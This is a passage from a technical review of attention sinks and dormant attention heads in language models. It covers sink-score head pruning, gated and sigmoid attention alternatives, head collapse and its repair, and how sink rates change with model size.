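Researchers usually measure the cost of pruning as an average over a test set. Suppose that deleting a head raises the loss by 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) on tokens where the head is active, and by nothing elsewhere. The average increase depends on how common those tokens are:

$$0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01 \qquad\qquad 0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.20$$

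Pruning the head raises perplexity by about 1%, which is easy to miss, if the head is active on 2% of the test tokens, and by about 22% if it is active on 40%. The head does the same thing each time it is active, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of test text.

Testing heads one at a time makes the problem worse. A hundred heads might each look redundant because removing any one of them raises the loss by only 0.01 nats. If their effects add up, removing all of them raises the loss by 1 nat and multiplies perplexity by 2.7. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the heads were rarely active, because removing a group of heads that can compensate for one another would also increase the loss far more than removing any one of them.

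A multiple-choice exam is an especially weak test of a head that is rarely active, because it uses only one prediction per question. Written answers are a stronger test because they require many predictions. If a head's triggers make up 2% of tokens and occur at random, a 100-token solution contains at least one trigger with probability $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$. If a mistake at that point spoils the rest of the solution, a head whose removal adds only 0.01 nats to the average loss could be essential to most solutions.

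### Pruning by sink score

Sok, Yeom and colleagues explicitly connected sinks to pruning in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. In their first experiment, they scored every head in Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) and Qwen3-4B (1,152 heads) by its average attention to the start token on MMLU questions. They then zeroed the heads one at a time and measured MMLU accuracy.

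Deleting a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to that of the full model. Deleting a head with a low score gave more varied results and occasionally lowered accuracy. The effect was largest in Gemma-3-4B, and Sok and colleagues attribute this to the model having the fewest heads. Since deleting even low-scoring heads lowered accuracy only occasionally, most heads in these models look removable one at a time, whatever their sink score.

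Sink scores were highest in the deeper layers, where the average accuracy loss from deleting one head was close to zero. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, early heads had low sink scores but were also mostly harmless to delete. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had high scores, but deletions there sometimes lowered accuracy. This agrees with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding that the first token's value vectors matter in the early layers of Llama models. Sok and colleagues conclude that the sink score is a reliable sign of redundancy only in deeper layers.

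Their pruning rule has three steps:

1. Score each head by its average attention to the start token on MMLU questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.
2. Set aside the first and last layers, which stay intact.
3. Delete the heads with the highest scores by zeroing their part of the layer's output matrix, with no retraining or rescaling afterwards.

They compared this rule with two others. Mag-SP deletes the heads with the smallest weights, while Wanda-SP multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the inputs they typically receive. The three rules choose quite different heads. The overlap between the sink rule's choices and Mag-SP's, measured as the number of heads chosen by both divided by the number chosen by either, was between 0.08 and 0.17. For Wanda-SP it was between 0.22 and 0.49.

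### What a 12.5% pruning ratio counts

For whole-layer pruning, the ratio is the fraction of layers removed. A ratio of 12.5% removes 4 layers of Gemma-3-4B, including their feed-forward parts, or about 8.8% of the model's parameters.

Sok and colleagues never state what the head-pruning ratio is a share of, but their overlap figures for Gemma-3-4B are a strong clue. They fit a procedure in which each rule deletes one of the eight heads at 12.5%, or two at 25%, in each of the 32 layers between the first and the last, and the overlap is averaged over those layers. At 12.5%, the overlaps with Wanda-SP and Mag-SP are 0.2188 and 0.1250, or 7/32 and 4/32. At 25%, they are 0.3750 and 0.1354, or 36/96 and 13/96. With two deletions per layer, a layer's overlap can only be 0, 1/3 or 1, so the average over 32 layers would be a multiple of 1/96.

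On this reading, a 12.5% ratio deletes 32 of Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads, or 11.8%, and spreads the deletions evenly through the model. The rule would leave many strong sink heads in the deeper layers, and in any layer with few sink heads it would have to delete heads that hardly attend to the start token. If all three rules had the same quota per layer, this rule's advantage over the other two couldn't come from pruning more heads in deeper layers.

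### Benchmark results

The table shows accuracy before and after pruning by sink score. The multiple-choice figure is the average of eight benchmarks, including MMLU. Sok and colleagues do not report a 12.5% average for Gemma-3-12B.

| Model | Multiple choice, full model | Pruned 12.5% | Pruned 25% | GSM8K, full model | Pruned 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.392 | 0.263 |
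| Gemma-3-12B | 0.716 | – | 0.694 | 0.715 | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.631 | 0.491 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.861 | 0.317 |

Pruning 12.5% of heads with the sink rule barely changed the multiple-choice averages. The rule beat both alternatives, Wanda-SP and Mag-SP, on this average in every model. On Qwen3-4B, for example, Wanda-SP averaged 0.618 and Mag-SP 0.502.

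Pruning these heads can do much more damage on GSM8K, whose maths problems require a written solution. Qwen3-4B lost less than one percentage point on multiple choice but 54 points on GSM8K, though Gemma-3-12B lost only about 5 points on GSM8K. The other two rules did even worse on GSM8K, where Mag-SP left every model at 4% or below and Wanda-SP left Qwen3-4B at 18.8% and Llama-3.1-8B at 15.0%.

On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, Gemma-3-4B fell from 0.348 to 0.341 and Qwen3-4B from 0.750 to 0.543. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the sink rule did better than Wanda-SP on the two Gemma models and worse on the other two.

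Wanda-SP also does better at ordinary text prediction in the same two models. The next table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Full model | Sink score, 12.5% | Wanda-SP, 12.5% | Sink score, 25% | Wanda-SP, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.21 | 11.27 | 13.53 | 16.03 | 33.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.71 | 11.25 | 8.50 | 20.55 | 10.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.31 | 19.87 | 18.49 | 34.87 | 20.52 |

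Sok and colleagues conclude that perplexity on one set of texts is a poor guide to how well a pruned model does useful tasks. But the Llama result is direct evidence about whether the deleted heads were dormant. Perplexity on encyclopedia prose rose from 7.71 to 20.55, which is an increase in loss of $\ln(20.55/7.71) \approx 0.98$ nats per token.

### Whether dormancy explains the results

Deleting 25% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B hurt its performance on Wikipedia passages far more than it should have if those heads were dormant on prose. Some of them were probably doing something there, as expected if the rule had to delete a quota of heads from every layer.

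The heads may also have written a constant vector that later layers relied on. Sok and colleagues deliberately left out a correction, used in related pruning work, that restores the average output of whatever is deleted. Mean-ablating the heads instead of deleting them would show how much of the 0.98 nats comes from losing these constants.

Another weakness is that Sok and colleagues scored heads on MMLU, which is also one of the eight benchmarks in the average. They used only attention weights, so the rule can't have been fitted to the right answers. But the other multiple-choice tests resemble MMLU, so a head that is idle on MMLU is likely to be idle on them too. The average therefore includes few tests that would show the loss of a head that activates only on other kinds of text.

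Even on MMLU, the scoring didn't guarantee that heads could be removed safely. Pruning 25% of heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 0.653 to 0.524, the largest drop on any of the eight benchmarks. However, the test prompts included five worked examples, while the scoring prompts had none.

In the single-head ablations, high sink scores correlate with harmless deletion, but the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Under the hypothesis, a head looks redundant because it is dormant. Sok and colleagues propose nearly the reverse. They suggest that the model's representation of the text stabilizes in the deeper layers, so some heads there have nothing left to contribute and then attend mostly to the start token. They do not derive this, and they list that as a limitation. Both accounts predict the same correlation, but they differ on whether the head is still useful on other texts.

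Sok and colleagues also observed in attention maps from Gemma-3-4B that individual heads seem to keep the same pattern whatever the input. If that were generally true, sink heads would have no triggers and deleting them would be safe everywhere. They present this as tentative, and the maps come from MMLU questions, so it doesn't rule out heads like head 25 of Llama 2 7B.

### Two readings of the maths losses

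The losses on GSM8K initially seem to fit the hypothesis well. Heads that are idle when the model picks one of four answers may become active when it has to write out a calculation, so deleting them would severely damage its maths performance without lowering its multiple-choice scores.

A comparison with dynamic zeroing gives this reading some support. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the first-token score to choose heads separately for each input, and could zero 16.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's heads on GSM8K with little loss of accuracy. Sok and colleagues used nearly the same score to delete a smaller share of the same model's heads permanently, and lost 4.6 percentage points. Permanent deletion should reduce accuracy more if some heads are idle on one problem and active on another. The two studies differ in their prompts and in how they spread deletions over the layers, so the comparison is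 only suggestive.

The losses are also consistent with simple damage, in which the model becomes slightly worse at everything and errors build up over the many steps of a written solution. Mag-SP and Wanda-SP caused even greater losses on GSM8K, though neither looks for sink heads. The pattern of the damage also mattered in *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026), a study that silenced heads as models worked through GSM8K problems. At the same nominal dose, Qwen3-8B solved 90.0% of problems when the silencing was diffuse and 66.7% when it came in bursts. There were only 60 problems, and the gap shrank at a higher dose.

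*Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated attention heads in a model with 1,920 heads and tested it on competition maths problems. It compared "receiver heads", which focus on a few sentences of the model's earlier reasoning, with randomly chosen heads. Ablating 256 heads (13%) reduced accuracy only slightly, whether they were receiver heads or random ones. Ablating 512 (27%) left accuracy at 37% for random heads and 28% for receiver heads. Qwen3-4B's collapse after losing 12.5% of its heads is therefore much worse than these results would suggest, although the models and problems differ.

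In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), ablating a single head cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another. The researchers draw no conclusion from this. In the second model, one of three randomly chosen early heads also lowered accuracy by 45 points when ablated alone, so they couldn't show that the target head was special. They also hadn't separated worse reasoning from a failure to produce an answer in the expected format. If deleting one head can do this, Qwen3-4B's loss could come from one or two of the hundred or more heads that the rule deleted.

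The most informative measurement would be the pruned heads' output at each token in the intact model as it writes GSM8K solutions and as it answers multiple-choice questions. A second test would restore each pruned head only on tokens where its output in the intact model is large.

| Measurement | If the heads become active for maths | If the loss is simple damage |
|---|---|---|
| Output norm of the deleted heads on GSM8K, compared with multiple choice | Much larger on GSM8K | About the same |
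| Accuracy after restoring the heads only where they are active | Most of the loss disappears | Little improvement beyond restoring as many outputs at random |
| GSM8K loss relative to multiple-choice loss, compared with random heads from the same layers | Higher than for random heads | Similar to random heads |

Researchers would also need to count how many answers are in a readable format, and to sample enough random heads to see the full spread of outcomes. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution* recommends 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers. Sok and colleagues compared their rule with Mag-SP and Wanda-SP, but not with random heads or heads chosen by output norm, so their results can't settle the question.

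### Why the heads can go but the first token can't

Deleting the first token raises perplexity far more than deleting heads that attend to it. When Barbero and colleagues left out the start token in the small models that relied on it, perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. Sok and colleagues deleted an eighth of Gemma-3-4B's heads, chosen for their attention to the start token, and perplexity rose by about one point.

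Deleting a head removes its output, whereas losing the sink makes a dormant head write noise. In the earlier example with fifty ordinary tokens, the head's output becomes about three times as long if the tokens' value vectors point in unrelated directions, and about eleven times as long if they line up. This happens to every head that relied on the sink, in every layer at once, and the noise varies with the text.

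The sink depends little on the information in the first token. Barbero and colleagues also trained a model without a fixed start token. About 65% of its heads had a sink on the first token whether or not they added a start token at test time, and the loss was 2.69 with it and 2.70 without it. This model had learned to use whichever token came first as its sink, so it did not depend on a particular one. Xiao and colleagues found that putting back only one or two of the opening tokens did not fully restore Llama-2-13B's performance, so that model seems to spread its sink over several positions.

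Diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole text instead of adding one token at a time, seem to depend less on their sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the sinks in these models move as the text is revised, and cited earlier work in which masking the main sinks caused only minor drops in performance. Its method removes individual weights, not heads, so it doesn't test whether sink heads are expendable.

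### How the shares compare

The shares of heads that pruning studies delete are mostly much larger than the shares that researchers have found to be dormant.

| What the researchers measured | Models | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant on at least 95% of MMLU questions | Six models from 3B to 14B | 0.8% to 4.5% |
| Silenced input by input, with MMLU accuracy within 1% | Average of 14 models | 12.18% |
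| Pruned by sink score, with the multiple-choice average within 1 percentage point | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | 12.5% ratio |
| Pruned by importance score, with no noticeable harm | Translation model and BERT | 20% and 40% |
| Pruned by importance score for each task, with little change in average accuracy | OPT-66B | about 70% |
| Pruned while the remaining heads kept training | Encoder of a translation model | 79% |

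If the 12% figure held for OPT-66B, dormancy would account for about a sixth of its removable heads. This estimate is shaky because OPT-66B is several times larger than the models in the first row, and Bansal and colleagues used a looser standard of harm. The share would also change greatly with a different definition of dormancy. Over 90% of the heads in Llama 2 7B count as sink heads at the 0.3 threshold, which would more than cover the 70%, but heads with sink scores that high often have substantial outputs.

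If the reconstruction of the ratio is right, the 12.5% rule deleted about 120 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. By the output score, only 4.5% of the model's heads, or about 46, are dormant on at least 95% of MMLU questions. At least 74 of the deleted heads were therefore active on more than 5% of the questions, yet the deletion lowered the multiple-choice average by only 0.4 percentage points and MMLU accuracy by 1.9. Near-permanent dormancy can't explain why deleting those 74 heads had so little effect. Either other parts of the model compensated, or the benchmarks didn't depend on the heads' outputs.

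Sok and colleagues also tried to match the 12.5% ratio by deleting attention alone. This required removing the attention part of 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, or 68% of its heads, again starting with the highest sink scores. Perplexity rose to about 2.5 million, and the multiple-choice average fell to 0.331, close to guessing. Bansal and colleagues deleted about the same share of heads from OPT-66B with little loss, but they chose scattered heads by their effect on the task and left some attention in the most important layers. When most of the heads must be deleted, a high sink score is a much poorer guide than effect on the task.

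## Training models whose heads have another way to stay idle

According to the no-op theory, sinks form because the softmax forces a head with nothing to add to put its attention somewhere. If this is right, a model whose heads can output zero in some other way shouldn't develop sinks, and the toy model with ReLU attention didn't. Researchers have tried several such changes in real language models, and the sink on the first token mostly disappears.

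A model without sinks may still have idle heads, because a head could use the new way of outputting zero exactly as it would have used a sink. The model could then have just as many heads that can be deleted with little effect on performance.

### A constant in the denominator

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, argued that softmax is the wrong function for attention. It suits a forced choice among alternatives, but a head only adds optional information to a token's vector, and sometimes it has none to add. He proposed this change:

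$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

This is the variant described earlier that is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a zero value. It keeps the ratio between any two tokens' weights the same. Miller mainly wanted to remove the extreme values that make models hard to compress. He was "99.44% sure" the change would do so, but he ran no experiments.

A *learned sink parameter* generalises the idea by replacing the 1 with $e^b$, where $b$ is a number that each head learns. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use one. Miller's version is the case $b = 0$, and $b = 7$ has the same effect as the sink token in the earlier worked example. Unlike the logit on a real sink token, $b$ can't vary with the current token. This may matter little, since Guo and colleagues found that ordinary tokens all give the sink nearly the same logit.

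### The sink as a key bias

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters and 80 heads, on 5 billion tokens. They tried adding an extra key, an extra value, or both to every head. These additions are called biases because they are the same for every text. The table shows the sink rate at the added position and at the first token.

| Addition | Sink rate, added position | Sink rate, first token | Validation loss |
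|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| A learned token at the start of every text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned key and a learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| A learned key, with the value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

Any addition that included a key removed the sink from the first token, while adding only a value had almost no effect. Gu and colleagues conclude that the sink token acts as a key bias. Its key takes the spare attention, and its value need not contribute anything. The token's content hardly matters. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed there instead.

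A further experiment varied the size of the fixed value. With a value of norm 5 in one entry, the sink rate at the added position fell from 73.34% to 44.43%. With norm 20 it fell to 1.51%, and the sink rate on the first token rose to 25.88%. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72. Heads used the added position when attending to it had little effect on their output, but training produced a sink on the first token when the effect was large. This is good causal evidence for the value-state drain, because only the size of the value changed.

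The rise from 18% to about 73% is the most interesting result for head redundancy. Once heads had an easy way to add nothing, far more of them put a substantial share of their attention on that option. Some of these heads may already have been idle in the original model, for example because they attended to tokens with small values, so the rise doesn't show that idleness quadrupled. But removing the first-token sink didn't make the heads busier. The models also came to depend on the added biases, and deleting them after training significantly reduced performance.

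The sink rate also depends on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The rate was 15.20% without weight decay, 18.18% at the default setting of 0.1, 41.08% at 0.5, and 0.01% at 5.0, where the model had barely learned (its loss was 5.24). This partly fits Súkeník and colleagues' argument that a sink needs smaller weights than a diagonal pattern, although sinks also formed without weight decay. Two models with the same design and training text can therefore have very different sink rates. The extra sinks at 0.5 didn't come with better predictions, since the loss was slightly worse than at the default (3.80 against 3.73).

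### Sigmoid attention

A more drastic change is to drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, whatever the other tokens receive:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sigma(s_{ij})\, v_j, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

In Gu and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 18.18% to 0.44% and the loss from 3.73 to 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum, with nothing else changed, brought the sink rate back up to 30.24%. At 1 billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46%, but the loss was slightly higher than with softmax (3.10 against 3.07).

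A low sink rate is weak evidence that heads in these models are active. The attention weights no longer sum to one, so Gu and colleagues had to rescale them before computing the rate. Suppose a head gives each of fifty tokens a logit of −7. Each weight is about 0.0009, and together they total less than 0.05, so the head writes almost nothing. After rescaling, each token has 2% of the attention, and the head appears to attend broadly to the text.

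### A gate on each head's output

Another approach keeps the softmax and lets the model turn down a head's output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba's Qwen team. In its simplest form, the gate multiplies the head's whole output by one number between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token's vector $x_i$:

$$o_i' = g_i\, o_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)$$

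Here $w$ is a vector that each head learns. A finer version has a separate gate for every entry of $o_i$.

They compared more than 30 variants, mostly in a model with 15 billion parameters that uses about 2.5 billion of them for each token. Each training run used 400 billion tokens of text.

| Change to the 15B model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32 heads per layer) | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79% |
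| 48 heads per layer | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45% |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05% |
| One gate per entry of each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82% |
| Gates on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.18% |
| Gates on the combined output of all heads | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.41% |

Adding 50% more heads lowered perplexity by 0.07. Adding a gate to each existing head lowered it by 0.23, with less than a hundredth as many added parameters. Gates on the heads' combined output hardly helped, which makes sense if the benefit requires controlling each head separately.

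The sinks nearly vanished in the gated model, where attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% averaged over layers and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. Many of the gate values were close to zero, so heads in this model are still often off, even though this is no longer visible in their attention weights.

The better scores are weak evidence that sinks were harming the original model. A head's value and output matrices are two linear steps in a row, so a gate between them also lets the head compute things it couldn't before, and Qiu and colleagues credit part of the gain to this. One of their variants adds a function of the current token to the head's output instead of multiplying the output by a gate, so it can't switch the head off. It reached a perplexity of 5.821, achieving about three quarters of the best gate's improvement.

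Gating also helped in models with 1.7 billion parameters, whose feed-forward layers were narrowed to keep the total size the same. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130 and MMLU accuracy rose from 59.10% to 59.61%. The larger benefit was stability, as a deeper version with a high learning rate diverged without the gate but trained successfully with it.

### Sink heads as a mixture of experts

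*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* connects these designs by showing that a sink already works as a gate. If the sink's value is zero, the head's output is

$$o_i = (1 - A_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad 1 - A_{is} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \neq s} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{is}\Big)$$

where $A_{is}$ is the weight on the sink, $s_{is}$ is its logit, and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. In the earlier example, fifty tokens at logit 0 give $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, and the sink's logit is 7. The gate is $\sigma(3.9 - 7) \approx 0.044$, so the head is almost off. If one token's logit rises to 10, the gate rises to about 0.95.

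The researchers compare this to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router chooses a few of many feed-forward blocks for each token. The heads correspond to the experts and the sink to the router. The analogy is limited because a mixture of experts saves computation by skipping the blocks it doesn't choose, while the model computes every attention head in full.

Qiu and colleagues' gate depends only on the current token's vector, whereas the sink's gate depends on whether anything in the text matches the query. A head that should act only when an earlier token matches might therefore still need the sink's gate. Qiu and colleagues note that this kind of gate can also form in a gated model if some token absorbs spare attention.

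The formula requires the sink's value to be close to zero, and the researchers tested this by setting the first token's value to zero. Doing this in heads with a sink score above 0.75 barely changed Qwen3-8B's average over nine benchmarks, which went from 70.36 to 70.38. Doing it in all heads lowered the average to 64.10 and MMLU accuracy from 75.42% to 50.27%, a loss the paper wrongly calls negligible. The strong sink heads in this model get nothing useful from the first token's value, but some other heads use it.

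This may help explain why DeepSeek-V4 is an exception among the new models. It has a learned sink parameter, yet the paper notes that the first token still draws substantial attention. Some heads may be reading something from that token, or the learned parameter may be too inflexible for them because it is the same for every query. The paper doesn't test either possibility. It recommends counting attention to both the learned sink and the first token when estimating how inactive such a head is, since otherwise the head looks more active than it is.

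### Head collapse

Averaging a head's gate over all tokens in a set of texts gives a simple measure of how active the head is. A head that is mostly off has an average near zero. On maths problems from GSM8K, a minority of heads in each model had high averages and many had very low ones. The researchers call this *head collapse*, after a known problem in mixture-of-experts training where the router keeps choosing the same few experts.

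They found collapse in Llama 3.1 8B, in GPT-OSS-20B, which has learned sinks, and in Qwen3-Next-80B, which has output gates. This is the most direct evidence that heads still go idle without a first-token sink. In the models they trained themselves, collapse appeared earlier with gates than with ordinary softmax, presumably because the gate exists from the start, so training doesn't have to build a sink first.

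The measure reflects how open a head's gate is, not the length of the vector the head writes. The paper also doesn't delete heads to test the effect on the model. With ordinary softmax, the measure misses sinks other than the first token, as the sink score does.

In the 2-billion-parameter models, the same heads were the most active on every dataset. This is also some evidence against the idea that most idle heads have triggers, because if many heads were specialists, the most active heads should differ between datasets. However, the measure is an average over tokens, so it can hide rare activity that matters.

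To reduce collapse, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} H \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the heads' average gates}}{\text{mean of the heads' average gates}}\right)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads in a layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two of 16 heads have an average gate of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the ratio in brackets is about 1.3. If all 16 have the same average, the ratio is zero, whether that average is 0.9 or 0.1. The penalty therefore favors equal activity across heads but doesn't directly favor more activity.

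They trained models of three sizes with each kind of attention. The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks, without and with the penalty.

| Parameters | Ordinary softmax | Learned sink | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54% → 40.82% | 40.31% → 41.11% | 40.43% → 41.35% |
| 1 billion | 42.59% → 43.35% | 43.27% → 43.75% | 42.69% → 43.98% |
| 2 billion | 45.46% → 46.83% | 46.35% → 46.50% | 46.30% → 47.70% |

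Without the penalty, both alternatives beat ordinary softmax at every size. The penalty helped in all nine cases, by between 0.15 and 1.40 points, but it helped the learned sink least at 2 billion parameters, where ordinary softmax with the penalty slightly outperformed it. These gains are small, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between repeated runs. The penalty also lowered validation loss in every case, by less than 1%. The paper calls the output gate the best of the three, but without the penalty the learned sink did better at 1 and 2 billion parameters.

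Applying the penalty to an already trained model did not work at first. In Qwen3-8B, the heads that were already active stayed active, and the others opened their gates to match, so nearly every head was almost fully on. The researchers then exempted the most active heads in each layer. With this exemption, the penalty raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks from 74.31% to 76.01% in Qwen3-8B and from 56.50% to 58.97% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the same fine-tuning without a penalty. The gain in Qwen3-4B was only half a point.

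### Repairing collapsed heads

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* tries to make idle heads useful after training. It studies BLOOM, a family of open models that use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers the logit on a token in proportion to its distance, with a different rate, or slope, for each head. The paper counts a head as collapsed if more than half of its attention goes to the first token, and finds that 31% to 44% of heads meet this criterion in four models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters.

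The repair, which the paper tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, works as follows:

1. Replace the collapsed head's query, key and value matrices with random ones.
2. Set its output matrix to zero, so that the head adds nothing at first and can't disrupt later layers.
3. Freeze the rest of the model and train only the repaired heads on a small set of texts.

The first round treated 108 heads and raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 341, out of 384. The second treated 39 more and raised the number to 379. Without the random restart, none of the collapsed heads recovered in 15 training passes through the data.

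The count of healthy heads depends only on attention to the first token, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Nothing makes a head with random matrices favor that token, so the head could count as healthy before it has learned anything useful. All 108 heads in the first round recovered with either of the two training sets, which fits this explanation.

Perplexity is a better test, and the results are mixed. One version was trained on a curated collection of texts and the other on C4, a large set of ordinary web pages. The table shows each version's perplexity on 12 varied prompts and on C4 passages kept out of training.

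| Model | Perplexity on varied prompts | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original BLOOM | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Repaired, trained on the curated texts | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired, trained on C4 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

The repaired models improved on text like their training data and got worse on other text, which the paper describes as specialisation. Any brief fine-tuning on a small dataset could have the same effect, so the improvement needn't come from having more working heads. Another experiment in the paper also suggests this. Giving 14 healthy heads the same treatment, along with the collapsed ones, lowered training perplexity further, from 15.13 to 12.70 at its best point, before it rose again as the model memorised the texts.

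The paper also attributes the heads' collapse to the steepest slopes, but its own table shows that the collapsed group has the shallowest ones. At a distance of 100 tokens, ALiBi lowers the logit by about 71 in the steepest head and by 0.39 in the shallowest. A simpler explanation is that steep heads can't attend to the first token from far away, so only shallow heads can use it as a sink. ALiBi doesn't seem to be a special cause either, since Gu and colleagues' small models had nearly the same sink rate with ALiBi (20.78%) as with no position encoding (20.35%).

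### Unused capacity or dispensable heads

The repair paper argues against pruning collapsed heads because they are unused capacity, while pruning researchers treat the same heads as dispensable. Both can be right, since a head that does little now could still learn to do something useful.

They do lead to different advice, so it matters how much a model would gain from using the idle capacity. The balancing penalty improved benchmark averages by about one point. In Qiu and colleagues' model, adding 16 heads per layer slightly improved perplexity but didn't improve MMLU accuracy. These results suggest that busier heads help only a little, at least in models of up to a few billion active parameters. The BLOOM experiment doesn't change this estimate, because it can't separate the effect of reviving heads from the effect of fine-tuning.

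### Whether sink-free models can spare as many heads

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* lists as an untested question whether giving heads an explicit way to do nothing removes redundancy or only moves it to that mechanism. The paper's pruning rule couldn't answer this, because it ranks heads by their attention to the first token, which would be uniformly low in such a model. Researchers would have to rank heads by average gate value or output norm instead.

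The evidence on idleness favours the second possibility. Most heads in Gu and colleagues' models used the added key, Qiu and colleagues' gates were often nearly closed, and head collapse persisted in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. Deleting a head should have little effect on any token where its gate is closed, however the model closes it. None of these results measures how much performance a sink-free model loses when heads are permanently removed.

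The models in the head-collapse study would suit such a test because they come in matched sets that differ only in the kind of attention and the balancing penalty. Researchers could delete the same share of heads from each model, choosing those with the smallest outputs. If performance fell by similar amounts with and without sinks, the redundancy would have moved. The balanced models would test the main hypothesis more directly. If heads look redundant because they are idle, deleting some should reduce performance more in a model that spreads activity evenly across its heads. Balancing should make less difference if heads look redundant because others can do the same work.

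## Whether dormancy grows with model size

In the models that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, the sink rate was 18% at 60 million parameters and 45% at 1 billion. In published models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it is above 90%. These numbers suggest that sinks become more common as models grow, and there is fairly good evidence that the share of sink heads rises with size in two families of models. There is very little evidence on whether larger models also have more dormant heads, which write almost nothing. If they do, large models will look more redundant than small ones even if their heads duplicate each other's work no more often.

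### What the over-mixing theory predicts

Barbero and colleagues expect sinks to strengthen as models grow because the over-mixing bound rises with the number of layers, the number of heads and the length of the text.

The bound sums attention weights over a layer's heads, so adding heads raises it unless each head attends less to ordinary tokens. If each head in a 32-head layer puts 20% of its attention on ordinary tokens, those weights add up to 6.4. A layer with 128 heads has the same total only if each head puts 5% on ordinary tokens, which raises the weight on the sink from 80% to 95%. However, the bound also includes a constant for the size of the model's matrices, so a larger model could limit mixing by having each head write a shorter vector, without changing its attention.

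The no-op theory could also explain a rise in sink heads, because a larger model has room for more specialised heads, and a more specialised head is idle on more tokens. We therefore could not tell from a rise which theory is right, or whether the additional sink heads have triggers.

### Training runs that change one thing at a time

Barbero and colleagues trained models for only one direct test, the context-length runs described earlier. No model had sinks at the start of training, and sinks then appeared at a rate that generally increased with text length before levelling off. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that sinks did not form when each token could attend only to a small window of recent tokens.

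Neither group reports a run that varies only depth. Gu and colleagues did vary the number of heads per layer in their 60-million-parameter model, while keeping its total width the same:

| Heads per layer | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.50% | 3.78 |
| 2 | 12.95% | 3.76 |
| 4 | 10.68% | 3.74 |
| 8 | 18.18% | 3.73 |

The model with one head per layer had about the same sink rate as the model with eight, so more heads did not appear to lead to more sinks. These models are tiny, though, and each head gets narrower as the number of heads increases, so the result may not hold for models where the heads stay the same size.

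### Llama 3.1 from 8B to 405B

The best evidence that dormancy grows with model size comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Barbero and colleagues chose them because models from one family should have been trained similarly. They tested the models on the first 64 tokens of each of 170 texts, including medical abstracts, emails and chat logs, and counted a head as a strong sink if its average attention to the start token was above 0.8. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

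| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Strong sinks | Heads per layer that are not strong sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | about 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 73.49% | about 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 78.29% | about 28 |

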